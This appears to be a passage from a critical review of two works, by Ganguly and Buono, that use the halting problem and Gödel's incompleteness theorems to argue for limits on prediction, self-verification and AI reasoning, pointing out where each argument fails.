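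The following argument probably supplies the missing step. Suppose a chaotic environment includes a counter that can start at any whole number, and the environment's state makes a large jump when the counter reaches the step at which a certain program halts. If the program never halts, a predictor that doesn't allow for jumps has its usual horizon. If the program does halt, some starting number leads to a jump almost at once, so the horizon that holds for all starting states is close to zero. A method that computed the horizon in every such environment would therefore solve the halting problem.

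Ganguly's use of Gödel's second theorem is weaker. He infers that if a system can't prove its own consistency, it isn't guaranteed to verify that its prediction errors stay small in every case. But such a system can prove many general statements, such as $x+0=x$ for every number $x$, so the theorem doesn't establish which claims about accuracy the system can't prove.

At most, this shows that no single method gives the exact horizon in every computable chaotic environment. Ganguly concludes that long-horizon reasoning and self-verification "inevitably degrade, even for highly capable systems", but a failure in specially constructed environments doesn't imply this. Weather forecasters estimate their own horizon by comparing old forecasts with what happened, and they don't need a method that works for every possible atmosphere.

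In *A Non-Formulable Theorem* (draft, September 2026), Buono makes a broader claim about systems with finitely many symbols, starting expressions and rewriting rules. He argues that each such system, if it is consistent and expressive enough, fails to produce at least one theorem, the one that asserts the system's own limits. He applies this to security software, legal systems, economic models and AI.

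Part of the argument is sound. Suppose a system has only two rules for addition, one that rewrites $0+x$ as $x$ and another that rewrites $s(x)+y$ as $s(x+y)$, where $s(x)$ is the number after $x$. Neither rule applies to $a+b$ when $a$ and $b$ are new symbols, so the system can never turn $a+b$ into $b+a$, although the two are equal for all numbers. Gödel's first theorem also guarantees that a consistent system leaves some sentence undecided if it has enough arithmetic and a program can list its axioms. Buono acknowledges that this standard argument is available.

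Buono prefers a different argument, which fails. Each rule changes one expression at a time, and he infers that no series of such steps can lead to a conclusion about all the rules at once. But every formal proof is a series of small steps, and some proofs reach conclusions about infinitely many numbers. Buono requires that a system be able to code its own rules as numbers, which lets it prove things about those rules too. To prove that there is an expression to which none of its rules applies, the system needs only an example and a finite check. Buono's main theorem includes the claim that the system can't prove this, but a system with enough arithmetic for the standard proof of Gödel's theorem can prove every true statement of this kind.

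He also states that a program can decide whether any given sentence is derivable, because it can list all derivations. Listing them will eventually produce a derivation of any derivable sentence, but it may never show that a sentence isn't derivable. For consistent systems with enough arithmetic, no program can decide derivability for every sentence.

Buono then extends the result to all finite systems, "regardless of" their expressive power, although he says elsewhere that the question isn't well-posed for systems below a certain threshold. He argues that a system that represented itself would need infinitely many levels, but Kleene's theorem shows that it wouldn't. He also claims that no finite system can refute his theorem, but he assumes the theorem is true in his proof of this claim.

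The step to AI has the same weakness. Buono treats a language model as a table with one rule for each possible input text, and concedes that practical models probably don't meet his condition on expressiveness. He therefore combines the model with a program that checks formal proofs. If the checker accepts only proofs in a consistent system with enough arithmetic, Gödel's theorem limits what the pair can certify. That limit comes from the checker's logic and also applies to a human mathematician who uses the same checker. It doesn't imply that the model can't find its own errors, or that everything it states about its limits must have come from people.

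Buono's definition also covers ordinary mathematics, since he counts standard set theory as one of his finite systems. Set theory can prove that if it is consistent, it can't prove its own Gödel sentence. A program that lists all of set theory's theorems would eventually print this result without anyone having supplied it. Set theory still can't prove the Gödel sentence itself, because it can't prove that it is consistent.
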